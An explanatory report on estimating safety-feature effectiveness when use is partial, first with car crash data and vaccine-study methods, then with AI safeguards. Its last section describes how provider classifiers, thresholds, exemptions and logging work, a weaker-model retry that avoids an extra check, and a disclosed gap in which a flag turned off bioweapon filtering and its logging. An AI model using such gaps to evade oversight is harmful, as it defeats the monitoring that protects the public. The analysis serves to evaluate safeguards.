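Crash and usage data match better when both come from one manufacturer. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020*, matched records for 10.9 million General Motors vehicles to police reports from 14 states. Lane departure warning alone reduced single-vehicle road departures by 8 percent, and lane keeping with a warning by 17 percent. Leslie and colleagues suggest that low use of the warning may have limited its effect.

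The warning was on for about half of driving time in the 2013 General Motors cars that Flannagan and colleagues followed, which would make its activation effect 16 percent. For lane keeping, Scharber cites a rate of 72 percent in Chevrolets at the 2016 inspections, and dividing the presence effect by that rate gives 24 percent. The correction reduces lane keeping's apparent effectiveness from more than twice that of the warning alone to about one and a half times. Part of its advantage before the correction may be that drivers find it less annoying and leave it on.

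These figures are rough because one rate is a share of driving time, the other is a share of cars, and neither gives more weight to dangerous roads.

Leslie and colleagues describe another kind of dilution that follows the same arithmetic. In a sideswipe between two cars, either one may have left its lane, and lane keeping in one car can't steer the other. If the other car left its lane in half of these crashes, the measured effect will be half the effect on crashes in which the equipped car did. Lane keeping reduced same-direction sideswipes by 10 percent, which under that assumption would mean a 20 percent reduction in those where the equipped car left its lane. That is close to the 17 percent reduction in road departures, where the equipped car is always the one that left its lane.

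Vehicle researchers have discussed the correction for use more than they have applied it. One informal application concerns lane departure warning. *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) found that cars with the warning had 11 percent fewer relevant crashes and 21 percent fewer relevant injury crashes. An IIHS news release about that research, *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017), compares these results with earlier studies, in which the warning cut relevant crashes nearly in half in American truck fleets and relevant injury crashes by 53 percent in Swedish Volvos. Cicchino estimated that the new results would have been in line with the earlier ones if drivers had always kept the warning on.

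The release doesn't show the calculation, but the 2016 inspections allow a check. The warning was on in 45 percent of the cars that had only a warning. Dividing the 21 percent reduction in injury crashes by 0.45 gives 47 percent, which is close to the earlier results. The same correction raises the 11 percent reduction in all relevant crashes to only 24 percent. To reach 50 percent, the warning would have to have been on during driving that accounted for just 22 percent of the crash risk. Low use is therefore a reasonable explanation for the injury result, although that result was of borderline statistical significance. It probably explains only part of the gap for crashes of all severities.

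### The screening method

Event data recorders can show whether a feature was on in each car that crashed, but not how often it is on in cars that don't crash. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they know which patients were vaccinated but not what share of the population was. Suppose that 900 of a town's 1,000 residents have had a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of cases, and that the disease would infect a tenth of the town without it. There will be 9 cases among the vaccinated residents and 10 among the other 100, so nearly half of the patients will have had the vaccine even though it works very well.

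The screening method corrects for this by comparing the share of patients who had the vaccine with the share of the whole population. For cars, let q be the share of relevant crashes by equipped cars in which the feature was on. If H crashes would have happened without the feature, pH(1 − E) happen with it on and (1 − p)H with it off. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that the feature was on in a crash:

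q/(1 − q) = (1 − E) × p/(1 − p)

Rearranging gives the activation effect:

1 − E = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

In the earlier example of a lane-keeping system that is on for half the risk and prevents 40 percent of crashes while on, q is 30/80, or 0.375. The odds that the system was on are 0.6 among the crashes and 1 among the driving, weighted by risk. Their ratio is 0.6, so E is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4.

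*An assessment of methods for routine local monitoring of vaccine efficacy* describes the screening method as essentially a case-control method, which compares people who have a disease with people who don't. Here the crashes are the cases, and p replaces the control group. *Estimation of vaccine effectiveness using the screening method* (Farrington, 1993) explains how to correct for confounding and calculate confidence limits, using measles and whooping cough vaccines as examples. Confounding arises if, for instance, one age group has both low vaccination and high exposure to the disease.

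For a driving feature, the type of road can replace the age group. The table uses the earlier example of lane keeping on highways and winding rural roads, with ten times as much driving and a system that prevents 40 percent of crashes while it is on.

| Road | Share of miles with system on | Crashes with it on | Crashes with it off | Estimated activation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 90% | 378 | 70 | 40% |
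| Winding rural roads | 30% | 324 | 1,260 | 40% |
| Both together | 72% | 702 | 1,330 | 79% |

Pooling data from all types of road nearly doubles the estimate, because the system is off where most of the crashes happen. Calculating the effect separately for each type of road gives the right answer, even though each rate of use is just the share of miles driven with the system on. This works only if, within each type of road, drivers are no more likely to turn the system off on the dangerous stretches. It also requires a usage study that records the type of road, and inspecting parked cars can't provide that information.

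### Small effects and rare settings

*Conditions of validation and use of the screening method* (1993) found that the method's formula can be badly biased when a vaccine's efficacy is low, but that the bias is under 1 percent when efficacy is above 80 percent. Lane systems are much less effective than that, so the formula could give badly biased estimates for them.

Suppose a lane system prevents 10 percent of crashes while on, it is on during half of drivers' exposure to crash risk, and investigators have records of 100 relevant crashes. Over many such samples, the formula's estimates would average about 8 percent rather than 10. The variation between samples is a bigger problem, since the 95 percent interval would typically run from about 39 percent fewer crashes to 33 percent more.

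Features that almost everyone leaves on cause a different problem, because the estimate then depends on the few cars with the feature off. Emergency braking was on in 149 of the 150 crashed Hondas that Wiacek and colleagues examined. In an earlier check of 184 Hondas at dealerships, forward collision warning was on in all but one. Using these shares as q and p gives odds of 149 and 183, and an apparent activation effect of 19 percent. If one more of the crashed Hondas had had the system off, the estimate would jump to 60 percent. Dividing the measured reduction by p is far more stable. PARTS's 49 percent reduction from emergency braking becomes 51 percent if p is 0.96.

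Enough of the same Hondas had their lane systems on, and enough had them off, to allow a calculation, but the result depends heavily on the source of p. The system was on in 73 of the 150 crashed cars and in 280 of the 374 Hondas in the 2023 inspections by Cox and colleagues. With these counts, the screening formula gives an activation effect of 68 percent, with an interval of 53 to 79 percent from sampling error alone. But in the earlier check of 184 Hondas, lane departure warning was on in only a third. With that rate, the system appears to raise the crash rate by 90 percent, with an interval of 22 to 195 percent.

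Both intervals exclude zero, but in opposite directions, and neither result is an estimate of the lane system's effect. The 150 crashes were of every type, including many that no lane system could affect. No recorder showed the lane system warning the driver or steering in the five seconds before impact. If a tenth of the crashes were relevant and the system prevented every one of those while on, the apparent effect across all crashes would be only about 10 percent. The gap between the crashed cars and either dealership sample must therefore come mainly from differences in the cars, their drivers or the years. Wiacek and colleagues reported the settings but did not attempt such a calculation. They suggested that later work could examine whether relevant crashes had occurred because a system was off.

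Recorder data could support a better comparison if p also came from crashes. An analyst could calculate the odds that the lane system was on in Hondas that ran off the road, and compare them with the odds in Hondas hit from behind. Both groups would then share the same make, years and crash sample. The Hondas hit from behind would still represent driving in traffic better than driving on empty rural roads, so the analyst would also need to separate the crashes by type of road.

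Such a study would need many more cars. If the system is on for half of drivers' exposure to crash risk and prevents 20 percent of crashes while on, an analyst would need roughly 1,250 crashes of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Wiacek and colleagues had 150 crashes of all kinds from five years of sampling.

### What disagreement between the methods reveals

The earlier example of careful and careless drivers shows what happens when an analyst applies both methods with the wrong p. The careful drivers keep the feature on and cover half the miles. The presence effect is 10 percent. The feature was on in 60 of the 360 crashes by equipped cars, so the odds that it was on in a crash are 60 to 300, or 0.2.

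| Value used for p | Dividing the presence effect by use | Screening method | True activation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, the share of miles | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.25, the risk-weighted use | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Dividing by the share of miles gives the wrong percentage because it mixes two baselines. Equipped cars have 0.2 fewer crashes per million miles than unequipped cars. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.4 crashes prevented per million miles driven with the feature on. This is correct because the careful drivers' rate fell from 1 to 0.6. But to get the percentage, the analyst has in effect divided 0.4 by the average rate of 2 crashes per million miles instead of the careful drivers' own rate without the feature, which was 1. An analyst who knows only the share of miles can therefore still report the number of crashes prevented per million miles of use, if the other assumptions hold.

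The screening method fails because it assumes that careful drivers without the feature would crash as often as careless ones. With p at 0.5, it gives the same 80 percent as a direct comparison of crash rates with the feature on and off.

As the assumed p rises, the division gives a smaller activation effect and the screening method gives a larger one. If the presence effect and q are both correct, the two methods agree at only one value of p. When the division gives a much lower answer than the screening method, the assumed rate of use is probably too high, as it would be if drivers turn the feature off where they are most likely to crash. A much higher answer suggests that the rate is too low.

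The two answers can disagree even when p is right. If cautious people are more likely to buy the feature, the presence effect is too large, and so is the result of the division. The screening method uses only equipped cars, so differences between buyers and nonbuyers don't affect it in this way. If drivers become careless whenever the feature is off, the presence effect shrinks and crashes with the feature off become more common, so the two answers move further apart. The analyst can infer from the disagreement that at least one assumption has failed, but needs other evidence to find out which one.

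An analyst who has no usage study but trusts both the presence effect and q can solve for the p at which the methods agree. A share 1 − D of the expected crashes still happens, and in a share 1 − q of those the feature is off. Since a feature that is off prevents nothing, these are all the crashes expected in the off periods, so:

1 − p = (1 − D) × (1 − q)

In the example, 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, so p is 0.25 and E is 0.10/0.25, or 40 percent. This gives the right answer without a count of miles, but comparing the methods is no longer an independent check, because they will agree by construction even if cautious buyers account for more of the presence effect than the feature does.

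## What can be learned when the rate of use is unknown

For many features, nobody has inspected cars or read crash recorders to find the risk-weighted use, p. The presence effect, D, still limits the activation effect, E. Because D = pE and neither p nor E can exceed 100 percent, each must be at least D. To get a narrower range, an analyst has to add an assumption or another measurement.

### Bounds from the presence effect

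PARTS estimated that cars with emergency braking have 49.1 percent fewer front-to-rear striking crashes. If the feature does nothing when switched off, it must prevent at least 49.1 percent of these crashes when on, and it must have been on for at least 49.1 percent of the risk. Every driver could leave it on and it could prevent 49.1 percent of the crashes, or it could be on for 49.1 percent of the risk and prevent all of them. The crash data fit these two cases, and everything in between, equally well.

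Statisticians call the ends of such a range bounds. Unlike a confidence interval, the range doesn't shrink as the number of crashes grows. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, which here reduces the lower bound to 48.5 percent.

Assuming a plausible range for p narrows the bounds. The usage studies found that emergency braking was on in 93 to 99 percent of cars or driving time, which would put the activation effect between 49.6 and 52.8 percent. The studies did not give extra weight to dangerous driving, so a cautious analyst might allow p to be as low as 80 percent. That would raise the upper bound to 61.4 percent, which is still informative.

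Bounds are much less useful for a feature with a small presence effect. Lane keeping with a warning reduced road departures by 5.3 percent, so its activation effect could be from 5.3 to 100 percent. If the rate of use, p, is between 30 and 90 percent, the range narrows to 5.9 to 17.7 percent.

All these figures assume that having the feature changes nothing while it is off. Let h be the proportional fall in harm during the off periods, so that a negative h means a rise. Then:

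D = pE + (1 − p)h

The presence effect D is now a weighted average of E and h, so E can be smaller than D only if h is larger than D. For emergency braking, the feature would have to prevent more than 49.1 percent of crashes while it is off, which is hard to believe. For lane departure warning alone, D is only 2 percent. Drivers who have learned from the warning to signal could plausibly have 3 percent fewer crashes with it off, in which case the warning might prevent less than 2 percent of crashes, or none, while it is on.

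If emergency braking is on for 80 percent of the risk, E is 61.4 percent. It would be 63.9 percent if off-period crashes rose by 10 percent, and 58.9 percent if they fell by 10 percent.

### If drivers never turned it off

A regulator who wants to remove the off switch also needs to know how the feature would affect the driving that owners now do with it turned off. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds for such questions by assigning each unobserved outcome its best and worst possible values.

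Suppose that 1,000 cars without a feature have 10 crashes in a year, and 1,000 similar cars with it have 6. Of those 6, 4 involve the 800 cars with the feature on and 2 involve the 200 with it off. If all 1,000 drivers had it on, the 800 would still have 4 crashes. The other 200 might have none or might all crash, so the total could be anywhere from 4 to 204. The data alone therefore can't rule out that forcing the feature on would greatly increase crashes. If an analyst assumes that the feature never causes a crash, those 200 cars would have at most the 2 crashes they had with it off, and the highest possible total falls from 204 to 6. Leaving the feature on in every car would then prevent between 40 and 60 percent of the 10 crashes expected without it.

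Manski's bounds require only the weak assumption that the two groups would have the same average outcome if the feature were on in every car, and likewise if it were off in every car. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* compares them with later bounds by James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil, which require more assumptions, including a model of how people come to receive the treatment.

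Balke and Pearl (1997) derived bounds for the case where presence, activation and harm are all yes-or-no variables. The software package *bpbounds*, from MRCIEU, an epidemiology group at the University of Bristol, calculates them. It also handles data in which one study measures the outcome and another measures the treatment, as is usual with crash files and dealership inspections, but the bounds are then wider. In the example, nobody would know how many of the 6 crashes happened with the feature on, and the total with every feature on could be anywhere from 0 to 206. For rare events such as crashes, assuming that the feature does no harm helps far more than the software can.

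### Presence as a faulty record of activation

An analyst who counts every equipped car as having the feature on misclassifies the equipped cars that have it off. The errors all go in one direction, because no unequipped car has the feature on. Economists have the same problem with surveys that ask people whether they took part in a program.

Ura (2018), in *Heterogeneous treatment effects with mismeasured endogenous treatment*, derived bounds for cases where the record of treatment is unreliable and people choose whether to take the treatment. Applied to cars, the approach assumes that a car with the feature off behaves like one without it. The frequency of any entry in the records can then differ between equipped and unequipped cars by at most the share of equipped cars with the feature on.

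Suppose a survey covers the owners of the 2,000 cars in the example. Of the 1,000 owners with the feature, 600 say they have it on. Of the 1,000 without it, 50 mistakenly say the same. The difference is 55 percentage points, so at least 55 percent of the equipped cars had the feature on. Equipped cars had 4 fewer crashes per 1,000. If only 55 percent had the feature on, it prevented 4/0.55, or 7.3, crashes per 1,000 cars that had it on. If all of them did, it prevented 4. The true figure in the example is 5, because 80 percent had it on.

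Another record can tighten the bounds, even if its errors are related to those in the survey. Suppose that the survey, a dealer's inspection, or both list the feature as on for 750 equipped and 70 unequipped cars. At least 68 percent then had it on, and the upper bound falls from 7.3 to 5.9. Ura shows that the extra record can be any variable that depends on activation, including another outcome, such as how often the car drifts out of its lane.

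The survey's errors may also depend on the outcome. For example, an owner who has just crashed might be more likely to check the setting and answer correctly. But the errors must not depend on whether the car has the feature, so owners who aren't using the feature must be as likely to answer "on" if their car lacks it as if their car has it. This condition might well fail, since a person whose car has no lane keeping is less likely to report using it. The analyst can't detect the failure from an impossible result, because the bounds always contain some value.

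A database that records only presence violates the condition completely, because its "activation" entry records presence too. Ura has a separate result for such cases that ignores the faulty record and uses only the outcome. Crashes differ by 4 per 1,000 cars, so at least 4 cars in 1,000 had the feature on. The upper bound is then 4/0.004, or 1,000 crashes prevented per 1,000 cars with the feature on, which would mean that every one of those cars would otherwise have crashed. For a yes-or-no outcome, this more general method therefore adds no upper limit to the simple bounds.

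### Extra measurements that narrow the answer

A study of how often the records are wrong can help tighten the bounds on a safeguard's effect. Tommasi and Zhang (2020) show how to use such error rates in *Bounding Program Benefits When Participation Is Misreported*. They cite research that compared surveys with government files and found that 23 percent of households that received food stamps failed to report them in one national survey, 35 percent in another and 50 percent in a third.

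The same approach could work for police reports. Suppose officers record lane keeping as on in 20 percent of equipped cars in control crashes, and never record it as on when it was off. If a comparison with event data recorders showed that officers correctly record 30 to 50 percent of active systems as on, the true share of these cars with lane keeping on would be between 40 and 67 percent. An analyst without such a comparison can still try several error rates and report how the estimate changes, a check that Tommasi and Zhang suggest.

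A single estimate is possible if activation is known correctly for some units. Calvi, Lewbel and Tommasi (2022), in *LATE with Missing or Mismeasured Treatment*, build two markers from the incomplete data, one for units known to be treated and one for units known to be untreated. Units with no information get neither marker, so the method does not require guessing their status.

In the earlier example, equipped and unequipped cars each cover 200 million miles, half with careful drivers, who keep the feature on, and half with careless drivers, who turn it off. Suppose that some owners answer a survey about whether they drive with such a feature on. The survey covers half of the careful drivers' miles with the feature on, a quarter of their miles in unequipped cars, and a fifth of the careless drivers' miles.

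| Cars in the survey | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped, feature on | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Equipped, feature off | 20 | 60 | 3.00 |
| Unequipped | 45 | 85 | 1.89 |

The crash rate with the feature on is 0.6 per million miles. The analyst needs to compare this with the rate for the same careful drivers without the feature. Only careless drivers drive the equipped cars with the feature off, while both kinds drive the unequipped cars. Subtracting the crashes and miles of the first group from those of the second leaves 25 crashes in 25 million miles for the careful drivers, a rate of 1 per million. The activation effect is therefore a 40 percent reduction, which is correct even though the analyst never learned p and the drivers who answered were not typical.

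The subtraction works because careless drivers answered equally often in both groups. Adding the rest of the unequipped cars would make the estimate wrong, even though all of them certainly had the feature off. The unequipped group would then have 400 crashes in 200 million miles, and subtracting the 60 crashes and 20 million miles would leave a rate of 1.89 crashes per million miles. The activation effect would appear to be 68 percent. The subtraction also requires that, among careful drivers, those who answered have the same crash risk as those who didn't.

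Calvi and colleagues also allow for markers that are sometimes wrong. In one of their comparisons, each marker marks 80 percent of the units it should and 10 percent of the others. An ordinary estimate from the faulty data would overstate the effect by 43 percent, and the new method would overstate it by 29 percent. Without the wrong marks, the ordinary estimate would be off by 25 percent and the new method would have no error. When markers are wrong 20 percent of the time, the new method can do slightly worse than the ordinary one, so it needs a group whose status the analyst can be fairly sure of. Presence-only records contain no such group among the equipped cars.

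### Units that are always on or always off

Analysts sometimes try to estimate p from the outcomes with a hidden-group model. They assume that each car has the feature either always on or always off, and the records don't show which. Vaccine researchers use such a model for a "leaky-or-nothing" vaccine, which partly protects some people and does nothing for others (White, Griffin and colleagues, 2010, *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response*).

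An average effect alone doesn't show how large the protected group is or how much protection it gets. A presence effect of 20 percent could mean that a feature is always on and prevents 20 percent of crashes, that it is on in half the cars and prevents 40 percent of their crashes, or that it is on in a quarter of the cars and prevents 80 percent.

Comparing two groups of cars doesn't determine E, the activation effect. Suppose the same lane-keeping system reduces crashes by 24 percent in cars that alert the driver by vibrating the steering wheel and by 12 percent in cars that beep. If E is the same in both groups, the rate of use must be twice as high in the first. But the rates could be 60 and 30 percent with an E of 40 percent, or 30 and 15 percent with an E of 80 percent. Each new group adds one equation and one more unknown rate, so it can only raise the lower bound on E, which must be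 at least as large as the largest presence effect, here 24 percent.

E could be calculated if one group's rate of use were known. If a version with no off switch reduced crashes by 40 percent, E would be 40 percent, and the rates of use for the other two versions could be calculated from it. This again assumes that the system works equally well in all three versions, although the one with no off switch also operates on roads where drivers would have turned it off.

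### Using repeated outcomes

Repeated outcomes from the same unit can separate p from E. If some units have the safeguard on and others don't, harm will fall in some and stay the same in the rest. Let m be the average proportional reduction across units and v its variance, a measure of how much the reduction differs from one unit to another. The reduction is E in a share p of the units and zero in the others, so:

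m = pE

v = p(1 − p)E²

Dividing v by m² leaves (1 − p)/p, and therefore:

p = 1/(1 + v/m²)

If m is 0.2 and v is 0.04, then v/m² is 1, p is 0.5 and E is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

v is hard to measure because the counts also vary by chance. Take an AI service where, without a content filter, 10 percent of requests from every account produce a harmful answer. In accounts listed as filtered, the figure is 8 percent, so m is 0.2. If the filter had lowered the risk equally in all of these accounts, 64 in 10,000 (8 percent squared) would have harmful answers to both of two requests. Suppose the logs show 68. The extra 4 in 10,000, divided by the square of the 10 percent baseline, gives a variance v of 0.04. Half the accounts therefore had a working filter, which prevented 40 percent of harmful answers in those accounts.

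Two requests per account are enough here only because the harm rate with the filter off can be estimated from the unfiltered accounts. Without those accounts, there would be three unknowns: the size of one group and the harm rate in each. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains that two yes-or-no outcomes per unit give only two independent equations. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that 2m − 1 observations per unit are always enough to separate m hidden groups, and that one fewer can fail. Two groups therefore need three observations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same rule to labels from language models, where error rates can be estimated from three repeated judgments of each item without knowing the correct answers.

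Crashes are too rare for this to work well. If each car has a 1 percent chance of a relevant crash per year, the same comparison is between 68 and 64 cars per million with crashes in both of two years. An analyst would need about 31 million equipped cars for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Accounts that send many requests are far more informative. With the 10 percent baseline and 100 requests per account, an unfiltered account would average 10 harmful answers and a filtered one 6, and fewer than 100 accounts would give the same chance of detecting that two groups exist. The real rate of harmful answers may be much lower than 10 percent, which would remove much of this advantage.

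### When baseline risk varies

The formula fails if units differ in risk for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Suppose the filter runs for every account and prevents 20 percent of harmful answers. Without it, half the accounts would have a harm rate of 7.5 percent and half 12.5 percent, because their users ask for different things. With it, the rates are 6 and 10 percent, the same as in the earlier example, where half the accounts had no filter and the filter prevented 40 percent of harmful answers in the rest. More requests from the filtered accounts would not distinguish the two cases, however many were collected.

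Repeated requests from unfiltered accounts can help, since they would show that those accounts' rates also vary. If baseline risk is unrelated to whether the filter runs, an analyst can allow for that variation and recover the right answer. But this correction also fails when use is selective. For the careful and careless drivers, it gives an impossible activation effect of 136 percent, because the drivers with the highest risk are also the ones who turn the feature off.

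The model also fails when units switch the safeguard on and off. If every driver has lane keeping on during the driving that carries half of their risk, every car gets the same 20 percent reduction and v is zero. The formula then gives a p of 100 percent and an E of 20 percent, but the true figures are 50 and 40 percent.

The timing of the first harmful event gives related information. In the original filter example, half the accounts are filtered and the presence effect is 20 percent on the first request. Unfiltered accounts tend to have a harmful answer sooner, so among accounts with no harmful answer in ten requests, 61 percent are filtered, and the reduction on the next request is 24 percent. The reduction would approach 40 percent as the remaining unfiltered accounts had harmful answers and left the group. For cars with a 1 percent yearly risk, so few would leave the group that the change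 would be too small to detect.

Uneven baseline risk can hide this rise. White and colleagues modeled malaria vaccine trials and found that the vaccine looks more effective than it is when people's responses to it vary, and less effective when their exposure to mosquitoes varies. People who are bitten most tend to become infected whether or not they are vaccinated, which makes the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups look more alike. A steady effect over time could therefore mean that every unit has the same protection, or that the two kinds of variation cancel out.

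Halloran, Longini and Struchiner (1996), in *Estimability and interpretation of vaccine efficacy using frailty mixing models*, describe how to estimate the protected share and the degree of protection from such timing, and recommend fitting several models. Uneven exposure does not distort the interpretation if the pattern of exposure is the same in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Mehtälä, Dagan and Auranen (2016), in *Estimation and interpretation of heterogeneous vaccine efficacy against recurrent infections*, use data on repeated infections and warn that a wrong assumption about how protection varies can bias predictions for a whole population.

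### A sensitivity table

When none of these extra measurements exists, an analyst can calculate E under several assumptions and publish all the results. Besides p, the calculation needs h, the fall in harm while the feature is off, and b, the percentage by which buyers of equipped cars would have had fewer crashes anyway. The first step removes the buyers' advantage from the presence effect, and the second solves for E:

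D′ = 1 − (1 − D)/(1 − b)

E = [D′ − (1 − p)h]/p

The table applies these formulas to the PARTS estimates for emergency braking (D = 49.1 percent) and lane keeping with a warning (D = 5.3 percent). The values of p, h and b are illustrative assumptions.

| Feature and assumed p | h = 0, b = 0 | 5% more crashes while off (h = −5%) | 5% fewer crashes while off (h = 5%) | Buyers 5% safer anyway (b = 5%) |
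|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, 50% | 98.2% | Impossible | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Braking, 70% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 68.0% | 66.3% |
| Braking, 90% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Braking, 100% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 46.4% |
| Lane keeping, 30% | 17.7% | 29.3% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Lane keeping, 50% | 10.6% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Lane keeping, 70% | 7.6% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Lane keeping, 90% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 0.4% |

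For emergency braking, the rate of use, p, matters most, and the usage studies suggest that it is high. With p at 90 percent or more, every estimate falls between 46 and 56 percent. For lane keeping, the estimates range from almost zero to 29 percent, and knowing p would not be enough to choose between them. Even with p fixed at 70 percent, a 5 percent difference between buyers would reduce the estimate from 7.6 percent to 0.5 percent. Researchers studying lane keeping would therefore learn more from a better comparison of buyers than from another survey of how many drivers leave the system on.

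## What AI deployment logs record about safeguards

An AI provider can more easily know whether a safeguard was on than a carmaker can, because every request passes through computers that the provider runs or rents. Its software can log each check as it happens. Providers choose whether to build in this logging, and customers and outside researchers seldom see what they chose. In one large case, a single setting turned off both a safeguard and the record of what it would have caught.

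### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model to find a way into a company's payroll server. The provider has configured a classifier, a separate model that scores text for signs of danger, to check such requests. The classifier runs unless an exemption or a timeout prevents it. The software then compares the classifier's score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software blocks the answer, holds it for a further check or sends the request to a weaker model. Someone may later override that decision, for example by granting the programmer's appeal.

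A classifier is present once the provider configures it, but it is active only on the requests it runs on. If the log records only "passed" or "blocked" and not the score, an analyst can't distinguish a request that scored 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80 from one that scored 0.02. With the scores, the analyst could also work out how many more requests a threshold of 0.70 would have blocked.

Customers mainly see the interventions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the safeguards on its application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly to a model. According to the late November 2026 version of the page, OpenAI could temporarily revoke access to a model when an organization's suspicious activity passed a threshold, and further requests would return an error with the code "cyber_policy". For organizations with zero data retention, which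 limits what OpenAI stores, OpenAI also checked individual requests and could return the same error for a single one, even partway through an answer.

The number of these errors is a poor measure of how many requests were dangerous. If a customer's software keeps sending routine requests after OpenAI has revoked access, it might receive the error 500 times because of a handful of earlier messages. OpenAI may also cut off a whole organization if the customer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, so some of the errors may belong to people who asked nothing suspicious. Successful responses are also hard to interpret, because the page describes no field in them that would confirm that a check ran.

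Some users can see when a safety check is running. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's help page from June 2026 describes a notice in Codex, the company's coding tool, that a request needs additional safety checks. Codex then either continues the answer or shows the message "This content can't be shown" instead. API customers may notice only a delay.

The notice doesn't show whether the request itself or a high volume of risky requests from the same account triggered the check. In the second case, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from that account, including those unrelated to hacking or biology. The accounts checked most often would then be those with the riskiest histories, which would distort a comparison of checked and unchecked requests.

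Users may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this additional check. OpenAI's other safeguards still apply. An analyst who had only the completed answers would see a Luna request, with no sign that a check on a stronger model had come first.

Exemptions also make it harder to tell which safeguards applied to a request. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives approved security professionals fuller use of its models for work that its classifiers might otherwise interrupt. Each approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product. A model name in a request can also be an alias that points to different models depending on the customer's access. An analyst would therefore need the request log and the approvals and aliases in force on the day of the request.

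Customers may add their own safeguards. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each action before it happens, keep audit logs and "fail closed", which means refusing the action when the reviewer is unavailable. A customer's audit log covers these checks but not OpenAI's classifiers. If the system fails closed, someone reading the log can infer that a completed action was reviewed, unless the review was bypassed. They can't infer this if the system lets actions through when the reviewer is unavailable.

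The table compares what a provider could log at each step with what OpenAI documents as visible to customers. The last column lists what an outsider would typically learn from a public incident report.

| Step | Provider's log | Customer's view at OpenAI | Public incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard configured | Settings and exemptions | General documentation and the customer's own approvals | Often |
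| Executed on this request | Only if each run leaves an entry | A notice in Codex for additional checks, otherwise nothing documented | Rarely |
| Score computed | Only if the software saves it | Not documented | Rarely |
| Threshold crossed | Usually as a flag, if logging is on | Only through what happens next | Sometimes |
| Blocked or rerouted | Yes, if logging is on | An error, a notice or the name of another model | Often, if it is part of the story |
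| Decision overridden | Only if staff or software record it | The customer's own appeal or approval | Rarely |

### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that part of the company's traffic had lacked a safeguard for almost a year. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not protect any traffic on the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. On these platforms, people hired through outside vendors converse with the models and rate their answers.

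Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors screened them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. According to a footnote, such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

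The cause was a marker on the traffic that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The marker switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers flagged. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

That wording could mean that the classifiers never ran, or that they computed scores that the software then discarded. The Next Web writes that they did not run, but also that the flag switched off "the blocking behaviour". The contractors got their answers either way, but an engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know which happened. The engineer would only have to save the scores if the classifiers were already computing them, but would have to change the routing if the classifiers never received the traffic.

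Anthropic published its previous *Risk Report* in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The report did not treat the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so nobody had asked whether the classifiers covered them. Anthropic has since revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

### The review of old transcripts

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it later instructed Claude Sonnet 5, one of its general-purpose models, to check every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Running a detector over stored transcripts is called replay.

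Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), a French press account, reports that all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378 red-teaming transcripts.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The company reasons that serious help with a bioweapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is.

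The review is good evidence against widespread misuse, but it can't rule out a few serious cases. How much the review shows depends on how often Sonnet 5 would miss a dangerous conversation, which neither The Next Web nor rud.is reports. If there had been four dangerous conversations and Sonnet 5 had an independent 50 percent chance of flagging each, it would have missed all four about 6 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance for each, it would have missed all four once in 10,000 reviews.

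The Next Web reports that Sonnet 5 checked what people wrote, but its article does not mention a separate check of the model's answers. A harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer, especially when someone splits a project into small technical steps. Checking only the questions is more likely to miss such a conversation than checking the answers as well.

The red-teaming transcripts are a further weakness because staff read only 30 of the 378. Anthropic says in a footnote that an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, and the job would also have given that person a reason to ask about weapons. If none of the 30 transcripts was concerning, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the number of concerning ones would still be about 34 of the 378. Most red-teamers were presumably doing their jobs, but a random sample of this size is too small to show that all were.

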